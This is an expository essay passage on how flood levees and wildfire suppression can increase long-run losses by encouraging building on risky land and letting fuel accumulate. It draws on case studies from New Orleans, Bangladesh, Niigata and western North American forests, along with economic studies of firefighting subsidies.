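Some evidence supports their assumption. In a 1964 letter to the Corps, reprinted in the Department of the Army's *Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity, Louisiana* (1965), the state's public works director wrote that development of all the remaining land in Orleans Parish, the city proper, was already "proceeding rapidly". By the mid-1970s the Corps had spent less than a quarter of the project's expected cost, but it estimated that existing development made up two-thirds of the property to be protected. Builders had clearly not waited for the levees, but they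 may have been counting on them, like the developers White's group studied in 1958, who started building as soon as the government announced a project.

The Corps later played down the levees' influence further. The New Orleans District's *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1978 Civil Works Budget* (1977) attributed 3% of the yearly benefits to more intensive use of land. The District's *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1985 Civil Works Budget* (1983) dropped this item. The Corps reasoned that hardly any land nearby had an appreciably lower risk of hurricane flooding, so there was little sign that protection had changed where people built. If so, the suburbs would have been built on low ground somewhere in the region anyway, but not necessarily on this low ground, and a shrinking city may not have needed to spread so far.

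There is less doubt about St. Charles Parish. The state's letter predicted rapid growth there once the levee and a new interstate highway were finished. The Corps calculated that the gates at the lake's outlets would by themselves remove nearly all the flood damage in the parish. The economic justification for the separate St. Charles levee, which would cost $204,000 a year, was therefore entirely the added exposure from new development, for which the levee would raise land values by $350,000 a year.

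The project as a whole could be justified without counting new development. It was to cost about $3.1 million a year, and the damage prevented to existing buildings alone would have been worth three and a half times that. New development was much more important to the case for the levees around the empty eastern districts, and a smaller project that protected only the built-up areas might also have been justified, at a lower cost.

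### The gains from living behind levees

Even if the levees did cause the building, people might still be better off, because living near water has benefits. Ezra Boyd, a geographer at Louisiana State University, made this case in a study for the advocacy group Levees.org. He compared the 881 American counties that contain levees or other flood defences with the rest, according to Insurance Journal's *Flooding Control Costs Are Outweighed by Regional Economic Benefits, Study Finds*.

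The average county with levees produced 3.3 times as much as the average county without them. Its residents earned $1,500 a year more, and its poverty rate was two points lower. In total, people in counties with levees earned $700 billion more in 1999 than people in counties without them. Boyd assumed that a tenth of this went in income tax, which would give the Treasury an extra $70 billion a year. Flood losses nationwide that year were $5.3 billion, and the national flood insurance programme had paid only about $36 billion in claims in thirty years.

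Most of the $700 billion reflects the number of people in each group. Counties with levees had 55% of the population and about 55% of the personal income, so their residents were hardly richer than other Americans. Even at $1,500 for each of 156 million people, the extra income is $234 billion and the extra tax about $23 billion. That is still well above the flood losses, but it is not a gain from levees. Boyd argues that rivers, ports and fisheries attract people to these places, and that the levees follow. His comparison therefore shows that waterside regions are productive, but not how much of that production would disappear if fewer of their people lived on the lowest ground.

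His account of Katrina has the same gap. He weighs about $100 billion of losses against the area's port, its seafood and $149 billion of royalties from offshore oil and gas. Those industries need workers in the region, but a port on the river's high bank can operate without a suburb several miles away on drained marsh. The useful comparison is between what each additional neighbourhood gains from its location and what it adds to flood losses.

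Boyd's comparison counts property damage, federal aid and insurance claims as losses, but not deaths. At about $7 million a life, close to the value the US Environmental Protection Agency then used in its cost-benefit work, 1,570 deaths would add $11 billion to the cost of Katrina. That would not reverse Boyd's national result, but it equals half the direct property damage in New Orleans. Many of those who died were old, ill or too poor to leave, and had gained little from the port or the oil. The estimate by Kates and colleagues also leaves out deaths, as well as trauma and the break-up of communities.

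### Side by side on the Jamuna

Most research on the levee effect comes from rich countries, and much of it compares a place before and after its levee was built. In Bangladesh, researchers can instead compare nearby places on the floodplain of the Jamuna, as the Brahmaputra is called for much of its course through the country. In the 1960s engineers built a long embankment on the right bank and left most of the opposite bank open. Parts of the embankment later eroded or fell into disrepair. As a result, places with good, poor and no protection have existed along the same river and under the same government for some sixty years.

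The levee effect seems to appear in Bangladesh, at least in where people live, since population density has increased more where protection is stronger. But in the 2017 floods, death rates were unexpectedly lower in the less protected areas. A plausible reason is that families on the open bank have more practice. They see flooding almost every year and know when to move their animals and where to go, while families behind an embankment may not experience a serious flood until the embankment breaks.

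The comparison has weaknesses. The government did not choose the protected bank at random, and a bank that already had more towns and roads might have grown faster anyway. Death rates in a single flood are also a poor measure of total harm, because they exclude the years when the embankment kept the water out. A protected village could have had more deaths than an unprotected one in 2017 but fewer in total since the 1960s. In a poor farming region, the harvests saved in years without flooding also affect health and survival in ways that a count of drownings does not measure.

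### The second channel on the Shinano

Burby's analysis of New Orleans dealt mostly with institutions and did not add up what each decision cost. Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki (2026) tried to do this in *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability* for the Shinano, Japan's longest river, which meets the sea at the city of Niigata. Their records cover about a century.

Farmers had been asking for a flood channel since the eighteenth century, but people in Niigata opposed it because they feared it would harm their port. A disastrous flood in 1896 settled the dispute in favour of the channel. In 1924 the national government finished the Okozu Diversion Channel, which leaves the river 60 kilometres upstream of the city and carries floodwater straight to the sea.

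With less water coming down, the river through Niigata looked wider than it needed to be. In the 1930s and 1940s the authorities filled in about 200 hectares of it for schools, hospitals, offices and housing, narrowing the river from 800 metres to 273. They designed the new channel to carry 1,530 cubic metres a second, based on a flood in 1925. Ishiwatari and colleagues estimate that the old channel could have carried about 4,500. The decision looked excellent at the time because the first 63 hectares cost 3.3 million yen and were worth about 50 million.

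Later, drainage works on the tributaries sent more floodwater down to Niigata. In 1972 the government completed a second diversion, the Sekiya channel, beside the city. Together, the channel and the narrowed river could carry 4,200 cubic metres a second, slightly less than the estimated capacity of the original river.

In 2015 prices, the reclaimed land was worth 290 billion yen and cost 223 billion to create, a profit of 67 billion. The second channel cost 365 billion. Counting the channel as a cost of the reclamation turns the profit into a loss of 298 billion yen, or about $2 billion.

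Ishiwatari and colleagues also give a much larger loss, about 12 trillion yen, in their abstract. Almost all of it is damage that three floods, in 1978, 2004 and 2011, would have done without the second channel. The figure shows how dangerous the narrowed river would have been without further work, but Niigata never suffered that loss, so 298 billion yen is the better estimate of what the city's choices cost.

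Even that estimate is shaky. To express the reclamation costs in 2015 terms, the researchers compounded them at 4% a year, which multiplies spending from the 1930s more than twentyfold. They measured the benefit by the land's price in 2015, which leaves out the value of about eighty years of use. This makes the reclamation look worse than it was. The result also depends heavily on the interest rate, since the reclamation alone shows a gain of 243 billion yen at 2% and a loss of 738 billion at 6%.

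The second channel was only partly a repair. It also reduces silting in the port, and in 1963 the prefecture planned to use it to reclaim another 109 hectares of riverbed and sell 73 of them. An earthquake in 1964 lowered the value of riverside land and ended that plan. Even if the river had stayed wide, it would have needed some levee work to handle the largest floods. The researchers mention this work but do not estimate its cost.

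The physical sequence is easier to establish than the amounts in yen. The first channel made it possible to build on the riverbed, and the building removed most of the river's capacity to carry a flood. The levee effect usually increases flood damage by putting more property in the water's path. In Niigata the development also made the hazard worse, because the same flow now rose higher between the banks. The 298 billion yen calculation leaves out the first channel's own benefits, which one earlier estimate put at 4.5 trillion yen, so none of this shows that the channel was a mistake.

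### Why governments keep defending what people build

Once Niigata had hospitals on the old riverbed, the authorities could hardly leave them to flood. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used a floodplain to illustrate this problem in a 1977 paper on why governments break their own rules. Suppose it would be best if nobody built on the plain, but any houses that were built there would be worth protecting. The government may announce that it will never build a levee, but people who expect it to give in once enough houses are standing will build anyway, and the government will then build the levee.

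The households in the earlier invented example show how this can leave people worse off overall. Each household values living by the river at $1,500 a year and expects to lose $2,000 a year to floods without a levee, or $500 with one. Suppose a levee costs $1.2 million a year.

A levee is a waste of money if the plain is empty. If 1,000 households live there, it is worth building, because it prevents $1.5 million of losses a year and costs taxpayers $1.2 million. The households foresee this and move in, and each gains $1,000 a year. Their total gain is $1 million, so society loses $200,000 a year. If people believed the government would refuse to build the levee, no one would move in, because the $1,500 yearly benefit of living there is less than the $2,000 of expected flood losses. Each household must also expect the others to come, since no government builds a levee for one house.

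This is moral hazard, because someone else pays for the protection. The households would stay away if they had to pay the full $1,200 each for the levee, but would move in if they paid only 30% of that, or $360.

Local governments in New Orleans were supposed to pay 30 percent of the project's cost. Even before Congress authorised the project, Louisiana asked for a substantial reduction. Congress later let the local governments defer much of what they owed, leaving a final payment of about $41 million due in 1991. In 1976 GAO doubted that they would ever pay their full share, partly because the legislator who wrote the deferral law had pledged to abolish the local share altogether. If Congress can later waive a rule that residents must pay for their own protection, that rule is no more credible than a refusal to protect them.

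*Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) models the commitment problem in detail for American cities. In the model, households choose neighbourhoods, developers decide where to build, and each decade the government decides which places to protect. A government that can bind its successors builds levees and then lets them slowly decay, because a promise to maintain them would draw more people onto the floodplain. Without that power, it builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move into the floodplain.

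That multiple comes from simulations, and the historical evidence for it is less clear. Ouazad and Kahn also compared neighbourhoods on either side of leveed-area boundaries over several decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936. House prices rose on the protected side, but population density rose or fell depending on how they set up the comparison, so the data do not firmly establish that levees drew more people in. The model also assumes a government that maximises its citizens' welfare. Real governments answer to developers and recently flooded voters, which would probably make commitment even harder.

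Rising seas make the problem more pressing on coasts. Ouazad and Kahn cite the economist Allan Hsiao, who documents moral hazard caused by Jakarta's flood defences. A government there must consider both people who might move to the coast and residents who could move inland. Each new defence gives residents a reason to stay, and as more of them stay, the case for another defence grows stronger.

New Orleans after Katrina shows how few choices a government has once a city exists. Some commentators at first suggested not rebuilding the city, but the idea soon lost support. Engineers had nearly restored the old levee system within 40 weeks, before most residents had returned. This was faster than Kates and colleagues would have predicted from earlier disasters.

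Refusing to defend a place would also do the most harm to people who had little say in building there. The neighbourhoods that received levees after 1936 already had cheaper houses and larger minority populations than others before the levees were built. Letting their levees decay might be efficient in a model that evaluates the policy as of the first year, but by the time the decay begins, families have lived there for decades on the understanding that the levees would hold.

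A ban on building avoids this choice if it comes early enough, and Kydland and Prescott said that houses go up because there is no such law. Local governments usually have the power to pass one, but they collect taxes on the new houses while the federal government pays for most of the levee. Burby proposes changing those incentives by having the national flood insurance programme insure whole communities instead of individual owners. A town that approved houses on low ground would then face a higher premium while the land was still empty.

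## Fire suppression and the build-up of fuel

Levees raise losses mainly by attracting new building, but firefighting can make the hazard itself worse even if nobody changes their behavior, because a forest that doesn't burn keeps growing and accumulates fuel for later fires.

In 1910, exceptional winds drove a fire across 1.2 million hectares of forest in Idaho and Montana in two days. The United States then adopted a policy of aggressive fire suppression, as *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes in Ponderosa Pine* (2014) recounts. The policy works very well by one measure, since American firefighters stop about 98% of wildfires before they reach 100 acres (40 hectares), as Kreider reports in *Fighting Every Wildfire Ensures The Big Fires Are More Extreme*.

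### How fuel builds up

In the dry pine forests of the American West, fires used to be frequent and mild. They burned through grass and fallen needles, killed seedlings and small trees, and scorched the thick bark of the large ones without killing them. Each fire consumed fuel that would otherwise have fed the next. Without fire, dead wood collects on the ground and young trees fill the gaps between the old ones. Flames can then climb through the young trees into the crowns of the old ones and spread from crown to crown. Putting out a fire today therefore makes future fires harder to put out, which researchers call the wildfire paradox.

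A fire that wounds a tree without killing it leaves a scar in the growth rings, which researchers can date to the year. In *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used 1,240 scarred trees at 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. They called a fire year large if at least a tenth of the sites recorded a fire. Between 1508 and 1899, large fire years occurred about every three years, and the longest gap was 12 years. After 1899, the mountains had no significant fire for 78 years. At the earlier rate, they would have had about 20 large fire years in that time.

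This gap began a decade before the 1910 policy, so firefighters did not start it. A railway had reached New Mexico in 1879 and brought millions of sheep and cattle, which ate the grass that used to carry the fires. Settlement had also disrupted Indigenous burning. Suppression then kept fire out for most of the twentieth century, while loggers removed many of the large, fire-resistant trees. Ecologists call the combination of grazing, the loss of Indigenous burning and firefighting "fire exclusion". Because firefighting is only part of fire exclusion, studies that compare forests before and after 1900 cannot attribute all of the change to it.

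### Suppression bias

Suppression also changes which fires burn. Crews can easily put out a fire that starts on a damp, still day, but can do little about one that starts in a drought with a strong wind. Most fires that escape are therefore extreme. Kreider reports that the 2% of fires that escape account for about 98% of the area burned in a typical year. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues named this effect suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024). It begins as soon as crews start putting out fires and does not depend on fuel building up.

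Suppose 100 fires start in a forest each year. Ninety-eight start in mild weather, and each would burn 200 hectares and kill 10% of the trees there if left alone. The other two start in extreme weather, and each burns 2,000 hectares and kills 80% of the trees there. Crews stop every mild-weather fire at one hectare but have no effect on the other two.

| Situation | Area burned per year | Trees killed, as hectares of dead forest | Average share of trees killed on burned land |
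|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 23,600 ha | 5,160 ha | 22% |
| Suppression, same fuel | 4,100 ha | 3,210 ha | 78% |
| Suppression, extreme fires 61% larger | 6,540 ha | 5,160 ha | 79% |

With suppression, the burned area falls by 83% and the forest loses 38% fewer trees, but average severity rises from 22% to 78%. No fire burns hotter than it would have without suppression, yet someone who visited only the burned land would think that fires had become much worse.

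In this example, suppression bias raises the loss per hectare burned, but it cannot raise the total number of trees killed, because crews only put fires out. Fuel build-up can raise the total. In the last row, the lack of mild fires has let fuel accumulate until each extreme fire burns 61% more land, and the forest loses as many trees as it would with no firefighters. With any more fuel, suppression would kill more trees than it saved.

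### Ten million simulated fires

Kreider and colleagues used a simulation to measure the bias because almost no forests are free of fire suppression. Crews put out some fires even in remote wilderness.

Each simulated fire started on a random day in a 150-day season, on a uniform slope with continuous fuel, and had its own sequence of daily wind and moisture. Kreider and colleagues ran each fire five times, changing only the human response. In the Moderate, High and Maximum scenarios, crews reached the fire after four hours, two hours and one hour. Their chance of containing it depended on its size and intensity when they arrived. If it escaped, they kept fighting it, but they had less success the more intensely it burned, and almost none above a certain intensity. The researchers call these scenarios "regressive", after taxes that take a larger share from the poor, because they remove a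 larger share of mild fire than of intense fire.

In a fourth scenario, called Progressive, crews made no initial attack. They let mild fire spread and concentrated on more intense fire, up to the same physical limit. In the fifth, nobody fought the fire.

The researchers repeated this at 25 levels of dryness with fuel held constant, and again at 25 levels of fuel with dryness held constant. Each set of simulations included five million fires and covered about 240 years of change at assumed rates.

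Kreider and colleagues measured severity on an index from 0 (unburned) to 3, and counted anything above 2.25 as high severity. The model estimated severity from flame length and the share of trees that flames of that length usually kill. Compared with no suppression, Maximum suppression more than doubled the average proportion of a fire that burned at high severity, and raised mean severity by 0.21 to 0.22 points. Without suppression, an equal rise would take 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario, or 102 years of fuel build-up. They therefore conclude that over a human lifespan the suppression bias has a larger effect than either climate change or fuel build-up alone.

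Progressive suppression reduced the proportion of high-severity fire by about 15–17%. Its effect on mean severity was equivalent to reversing 14 to 17 years of fuel build-up or climate change.

Suppression reduced the total area burned but made that area grow faster each year as the forest dried out. Under maximum suppression, the area burned grew by 5% a year and doubled every 14 years, compared with 1.8% a year and every 39 years without suppression. When fuel increased instead of dryness, the area doubled every 19 years under maximum suppression and every 94 years without it.

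These growth rates are easy to misread, because a small area can double with only a few more escaped fires. Suppose the burned area rises from 100 hectares to 400 with suppression, and from 1,000 to 2,000 without it. The burned area grows faster with suppression but is still only a fifth as large at the end. Kreider and colleagues worry that people adapt to the amount of fire they usually experience, so a rapid increase is hard on them even from a low level.

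The simulation can isolate the effect of suppression because the weather and the fuel are identical in all five runs. There is little doubt that crews stop mild fires more easily than intense ones, and the direction of the main result follows almost directly from that assumption. The size of the effect is less certain. For instance, the figure of 102 years of fuel build-up comes from one estimated average rate for the western United States. In a forest where fuel built up twice as fast, 51 years would be enough to match the effect of the bias, and fuel build-up would matter more over a lifetime.

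The model also treats every fire as if none had burned there before, so it leaves out the wildfire paradox. Kreider and colleagues think this may make their estimate of suppression's total effect too low. They found that the simulated fires had a similar pattern of sizes to fires in American records. The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area under Maximum suppression, and 98% in the records. This supports the model's account of which fires escape but doesn't test the finding on severity.

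### Forests that have missed many fires

Suppression's effect on fuel depends largely on how many fires a place has missed. *Climate change and California’s terrestrial biodiversity* (2024) puts the natural interval between fires at 5 to 15 years in California's lower pine and oak forests, so a century without fire there means about 7 to 20 missed fires. In chaparral, the dense shrubland of the state's lower hills, the interval is 40 to 90 years, so a century without fire means one or two missed fires.

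The Jemez Mountains have missed many fires. Since 1995, severe fires there have turned 61,100 hectares, a quarter of the landscape, from conifer forest into land with almost no trees. The Las Conchas Fire of 2011 accounted for 43,500 of those hectares. Before 1900, the patches where fire killed all the trees were generally smaller than 300 hectares. Pine seeds seldom travel more than 100 metres from the parent tree, so shrubs and grass take over the middle of a large patch. Wion and colleagues project that about half of the dry conifer forest will remain by 2055 if severe fires continue at the same rate.

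They also tested whether fires like these could have happened earlier without leaving a trace. They placed patches of severe fire, similar in size and total area to the modern ones, at random on maps of the scarred trees. No arrangement missed all the sites, and on average the patches destroyed 38% of them in a thirty-year period. Since those trees survived for centuries, severe fire on this scale probably did not occur among them. One weakness of the test is that trees killed long ago may have rotted away, leaving a record weighted towards places that escaped. But the sites are spread across the whole range, so repeated fires that each cleared thousands of hectares are unlikely to have missed them all.

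Many other North American forests burn less often than they did before 1880. Parks, Guiterman and colleagues (2025), in *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests despite recent increases*, compared fire scars from before 1880 with maps of modern fires at 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada. The sites burned 989 times between 1984 and 2022, which is 23% of the 4,346 times expected at the pre-1880 rate. In 2020, the worst recent year, 6% of the sites burned. That was the yearly average before 1880, when as many as 29% burned in a single year (1748).

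This shortage is probably somewhat larger than estimated, because the scar record omits some past fires and the modern maps include unburned pockets in the burned area. However, the sample over-represents forests where fires were mild enough for scarred trees to survive. It has few sites in the northern conifer forests, where fires naturally kill most trees. At the 35 sites in the study's far northern region, fire was 59% more frequent than in the past.

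Researchers disagree about how many dry forests resemble the Jemez. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* found no evidence that fire exclusion had greatly increased severe fire in the pine and mixed-conifer forests of western North America, and argues that many of them always had both mild and severe fire. *Historical, Observed, and Modeled Wildfire Severity in Montane Forests* (2014) mapped the change along Colorado's Front Range. Only 16% of the area had shifted from mild fire to a higher potential for crown fire, but this was more than half of the land where fires had once been mild, most of it at low elevations.

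*Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?* (2026) found no relationship in California's sequoia groves between the years since the last fire and the share of a fire that burned severely. It argues that hot, dry and windy weather mainly determines how fires behave. This is a fair challenge to the fuel explanation, because a forest with more fuel should burn more severely. But the ground that has gone longest without fire may also be the dampest, which would hide an effect of fuel. The Jemez record avoids that problem by following the same places through time, although the climate there became drier over that period.

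### Where suppression explains little

Chaparral normally burns in severe fires, and did so before anyone tried to suppress them. In September 1889, a San Bernardino newspaper reported days of destructive fires across three counties of southern California. Chaparral has enough fuel for a large fire in most years, so whether one occurs usually depends on a spark during the Santa Ana winds, which blow hot and dry from the interior.

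Keeley and Syphard (2019), in *Twenty-first century California, USA, wildfires*, distinguish fires driven mainly by fuel from fires driven mainly by wind. The two types burn in different places and seasons, and need different management. *Evidence of increasing wildfire damage with decreasing property price in Southern California* (2024) reports that each type accounts for about half of the area burned in southern California. The wind-driven fires cause most of the property damage, while the slower fires, which depend more on forest fuel, account for 70% of suppression spending. So even if decades of firefighting have made the region's forests more flammable, that explains little of its property loss.

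Even in chaparral, there is some disagreement about the effects of suppression. A 1983 comparison of southern California with Baja California, Mexico, concluded that suppression had led to fewer but larger and more intense fires. Later studies of Californian brushland (1999) and Los Padres National Forest (1997 and 2003) found no increase in large fires. These studies used fire records covering at least 50 years, while the 1983 comparison used less than 25 years of records.

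Fires are naturally so rare high in the Rocky Mountains that a century of suppression has prevented few of them. Higuera, Shuman and Wolf (2021), in *Rocky Mountain subalpine forests now burning more than any time in recent millennia*, used charcoal from 20 lake beds to reconstruct 2,000 years of fire in Colorado and Wyoming. Fires took an average of 230 years to burn an area equal to the whole forest, but at the 2000–2020 rate they would take 117 years.

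Higuera and colleagues attribute this doubling to drier air rather than added fuel. In the wider region, the area burned each year closely tracked how strongly the summer air drew moisture from plants. The doubling depends heavily on 2020, which accounted for 72% of the area burned in these forests since 1984. At the 2000–2019 rate, burning the whole area would have taken 398 years. But *Warming enabled upslope advance in western US forest fires* (2021) also supports the link to dryness. It found that high-elevation fires reached 252 metres further uphill by 2017 than in 1984, and that the dry air had moved up by a similar amount.

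In parts of the eastern United States, a lack of fire can make a forest less flammable. Parks and colleagues describe oak and pine woods where shade-tolerant trees have moved in and keep the ground cool and moist. Elsewhere in the East, highly flammable shrubs have grown under the pines instead.

### Whether suppression still lowers total damage

Hai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Fire Suppression Alter the Wildfire Regime?*, reviewed 37 studies from around the world. About two-thirds found that suppression reduced the number of fires, their frequency or the total area burned, and very few found the opposite. The studies disagree about the wildfire paradox, which the review defined as an increase under suppression in the size or intensity of fires, or in extremely large fires. The paradox appeared in 38% of the 50 study areas and was absent in 40%, and the results for the rest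 were unclear. Eighteen papers gave evidence against it and 11 gave evidence for it.

Some of this disagreement comes from how long the studies ran. Nearly half of the areas that showed the paradox were in studies covering more than a century, whereas 40% of those that didn't were in studies of 25 years or less. Fuel takes decades to accumulate, so short studies could easily miss the paradox. But most of the century-long studies are simulations, which are only as reliable as their assumptions about how fuel grows. Hai and colleagues conclude that the paradox is more likely in dry places, where the amount of fuel limits fires, than in damp places with plenty of fuel that is usually too wet to burn.

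The case for suppression is strong in some landscapes. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) simulated fires in Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain. Without firefighting, a changing climate increased the burned area by up to 64%. Strong active suppression cut the area by up to about 89%, and large fires made up a smaller share of what still burned, which is the reverse of suppression bias. In a 2012 model of three Spanish sites, which Hai and colleagues also reviewed, suppression increased the share burned by large fires. The result probably depends on how well crews can fight large fires in each model.

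Neither burned area nor average severity measures total harm. A hectare of mild fire in a pine forest may do more good than damage, while a few hectares of severe fire in a suburb can destroy hundreds of homes. Hai and colleagues' review covers the characteristics of fires, not the losses they cause, so it can't show whether suppression has raised or lowered total damage. Direct evidence is also scarce, and *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* (2025) notes that long-term monitoring of suppression's effects is still rare.

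The best evidence that keeping fire out can increase the total loss of forest comes from the Jemez Mountains, where frequent fires had left the old trees standing for centuries. Grazing and drought also contributed to the loss there, and a full account would have to include any property and timber that firefighters saved in the meantime.

Suppression may also concentrate fuel close to people. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* (2020) found that 74% of communities in Canada's northern forest are surrounded by mostly older trees, with no more than a tenth of the nearby forest burned in the past thirty years. In most regions, the land around towns had burned less than the forest as a whole. The towns have benefited from this so far, but an extreme fire that gets past the crews will have more fuel to burn near the towns.

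### Planned and managed fire

Land managers can replace some of the missing fires by lighting planned ones in mild weather, often after thinning the trees, or by letting some lightning fires burn while they watch them. Parks and colleagues report broad agreement among scientists that more of both are needed, and cite calls for a 10- to 100-fold increase.

Some places already allow more fire. Longleaf pine forests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida now burn every one to ten years, as they did historically. Managers of the Gila Wilderness in New Mexico and parts of Yosemite National Park changed their policy in the 1970s, which has reduced the risk of severe fires there. The practice may be hard to copy elsewhere, because these are mostly large protected areas or places in the Southeast where residents accept regular burning.

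Recently burned land can also help firefighters by giving them somewhere to stop a later fire. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* (2014) found in a simulation of Catalonia that crews who let more fires burn in mild years had more opportunities to stop fires this way in bad years. *Exploring Fire Management Strategies at the Wildland-Urban Interface* (2026) compared five strategies in a simplified model of a settlement beside wild land. Over 31 simulated years, each patch of land burned an average of 1.9 times with no management, 1.4 times with suppression alone, and 0.7 times when suppression was combined with controlled burning to keep the fuel down.

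There is less evidence from real landscapes. *Avoided wildfire impact modeling with counterfactual probabilistic analysis* (2023) notes that treatments such as thinning and planned burning can reduce the severity of fires on the treated land, but that there is little evidence of benefits across a wider area. This gap matters because much of the treated land lies some distance from homes, on the theory that it will interrupt a fire on its way to them. Planned fire also does not achieve everything its supporters hope for. The 2026 sequoia study found that mild planned fires did little to help new sequoias grow.

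More mild fire means more days of light smoke, though perhaps fewer days of the heavy smoke that large fires produce. Letting a fire burn can also be unsafe. Kreider and colleagues suggest that crews keep suppressing fires near homes and let mild ones burn where it is safer, but crews have fewer chances to let fires burn safely as the climate dries and people build more houses on flammable land.

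## Firefighting and homes in fire-prone land

Firefighting can add to wildfire losses by leaving fuel in the forest and by encouraging people to build there. If the government will pay to defend any house in the woods, more people may choose to live there. Planners call land where homes stand among or beside wild vegetation the wildland-urban interface. It held 12.5 million American homes in 2000, 52% more than in 1970, according to *Induced development in risky locations* (Kousky and Olmstead, 2012). This draft paper examines whether firefighting caused some of that growth.

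### Who pays to defend a house

Many large western fires start on public land, where a federal agency, usually the Forest Service, pays to fight them. For large fires elsewhere, FEMA can reimburse 75% of what state and local governments spend. Federal agencies spent $43 billion fighting wildfires between 1985 and 2017, while the fires did $51 billion of property damage, according to *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2019). Forest Service managers have told auditors that 50–95% of the agency's firefighting money goes to protecting homes.

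Suppose a house at the edge of a national forest costs $300,000 to build, including the land, and the government can expect to spend $60,000 in today's money defending it from future fires. A buyer who would pay up to $320,000 to live there, after allowing for fire insurance, gains $20,000. Taxpayers lose $60,000, so society is $40,000 worse off. If the buyer had to pay the $60,000 as well, they wouldn't build the house.

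The builder gains a sale and has less reason to group houses together or fit fire-resistant roofs, because nobody will send a firefighting bill that these measures could reduce. The county decides whether to allow the house. If it does, it collects property tax for decades and avoids a zoning fight with the landowner. Federal rules do little to restrain the county. Kestelman notes in a study of Californian housing that the federal government does not regulate new building in fire-prone areas or map those areas as it maps floodplains.

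This moral hazard can affect even a buyer who has never thought about firefighting, because the price of the house doesn't include the cost of defending it from fire. Crews probably also make homes safer, and that added safety may attract other buyers through risk compensation. *Priorities and Effectiveness in Wildfire Management* (2022) compared the edges of more than 1,400 western fires with the property nearby, and found that fires were more likely to stop as they approached homes, especially expensive ones.

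### What nearby homes add to the cost of a fire

Baylis and Boomhower obtained spending records from six federal and state agencies, partly through freedom of information requests. They linked 4,581 fires, which cost $10.5 billion to fight, to 9.1 million homes in 11 western states. To estimate how much homes added to firefighting costs, they compared Forest Service fires in the same national forest that happened to start at different distances from the nearest house. They adjusted for season, year, weather, slope and vegetation.

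They estimate that a fire starting within 5 kilometres of a home would have cost about 70% less to fight if there had been no homes within 25 kilometres. The pattern was at least as strong among fires started by lightning, so it doesn't arise only because people near homes start fires that are harder to fight.

The first few hundred homes near a fire raised the cost of fighting it much more than additional homes did. Having between one and 31 homes within 30 kilometres almost doubled the cost, and 300 homes multiplied it by five. More than 10,000 homes multiplied it by only 6.5, probably because crews need much the same bulldozers and aircraft to protect a village as a town. If a fire would cost $1 million to fight with no homes nearby, 300 homes would add about $13,300 each, while 10,000 homes would add about $550 each.

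Baylis and Boomhower then divided the extra cost of each fire among the homes it might have reached, and averaged over homes with similar fire risk and housing density. For half of the homes, the expected cost of future firefighting was below $500 in today's money. For the top 1%, it was above $12,700. These figures cover only direct firefighting costs. When they added the cost of keeping crews ready and federal refunds to states, the subsidy exceeded 19.6% of the home's value for the top 1%. It averaged 36% for about 11,000 homes in the places with the highest risk and the fewest neighbours, and 0.8% where risk was lowest. The published version, *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), also finds that the subsidy can exceed 20% of a home's value.

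### How many homes the subsidy attracts

Baylis and Boomhower did not observe anyone deciding to build because firefighting was free. They calculated the effect from an older estimate that demand for new houses falls by about 1% when the price rises by 1%. On that assumption, the proportion of extra homes is:

extra homes = firefighting cost ÷ (house price + firefighting cost)

A subsidy worth 20% of the price therefore produces about 17% more homes (0.2 divided by 1.2). By this calculation, the areas above the lowest level of fire risk have 2.3% more homes overall, or about 84,000, and the areas with the highest costs have up to 27% more.

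The calculation's weak point is its assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. That assumption is based on an estimate for new detached houses in general, but someone choosing between two similar valleys may care more about price than someone deciding whether to buy a house at all. If buyers respond twice as strongly as assumed, the number of extra homes doubles. Baylis and Boomhower themselves call the calculation back-of-the-envelope.

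It also compares free firefighting with firefighting that residents pay for, so crews protect the homes in both cases. The extra 2.3% therefore comes from making firefighting free, which doesn't itself protect anyone, so the additional homes can only add to total harm. They may also make fires more common, because people start many fires. Baylis and Boomhower found weak evidence that 1,000 more homes in a sparsely settled area raise the number of large fires nearby by about 4% a year.

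### Building near federal land after the Yellowstone fires

Kousky and Olmstead looked for an effect on what people built. By the late 1970s, federal agencies had officially given up trying to put out every fire and let some burn under supervision. In 1988, huge fires in and around Yellowstone National Park caused a public outcry, and the government suspended this policy until each park had revised its fire plan. For a few years, western agencies went back to fighting every fire, while managers in the pine forests of the Southeast largely continued planned burning.

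The researchers measured how much wild land became developed in four periods between 1973 and 2000, using satellite images and aerial photographs of 877 squares of western land, each ten kilometres across. They counted a square as near federal land if any part of it was within 2.4 kilometres, about as far as a burning ember can fly. If firefighting encourages building, development in these squares should have been unusually fast in 1986–1992.

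In the study's preferred model, development near federal land was 32% lower when agencies allowed some fires to burn than when they fought them all. Equivalently, development was about 47% higher under full suppression, which is close to Georgic and Klaiber's estimate for new levees. The amount of land was small, however. The model implies that full suppression from 1973 to 2000 would have added about 40 developed acres to each square of nearly 25,000 acres where any building took place.

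The result is statistically fragile. If the policy had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate as far from zero as 32% almost one time in ten, and simpler models showed no clear effect. The evidence was stronger when Kousky and Olmstead compared the years after Yellowstone with each of the other periods separately. They estimated about 40% less development in both 1980–1986 and 1992–2000 than in the years after Yellowstone. As their explanation predicts, they found no similar pattern in the Southeast, but only about 40 of the southeastern squares were near federal land, so this is a weak test.

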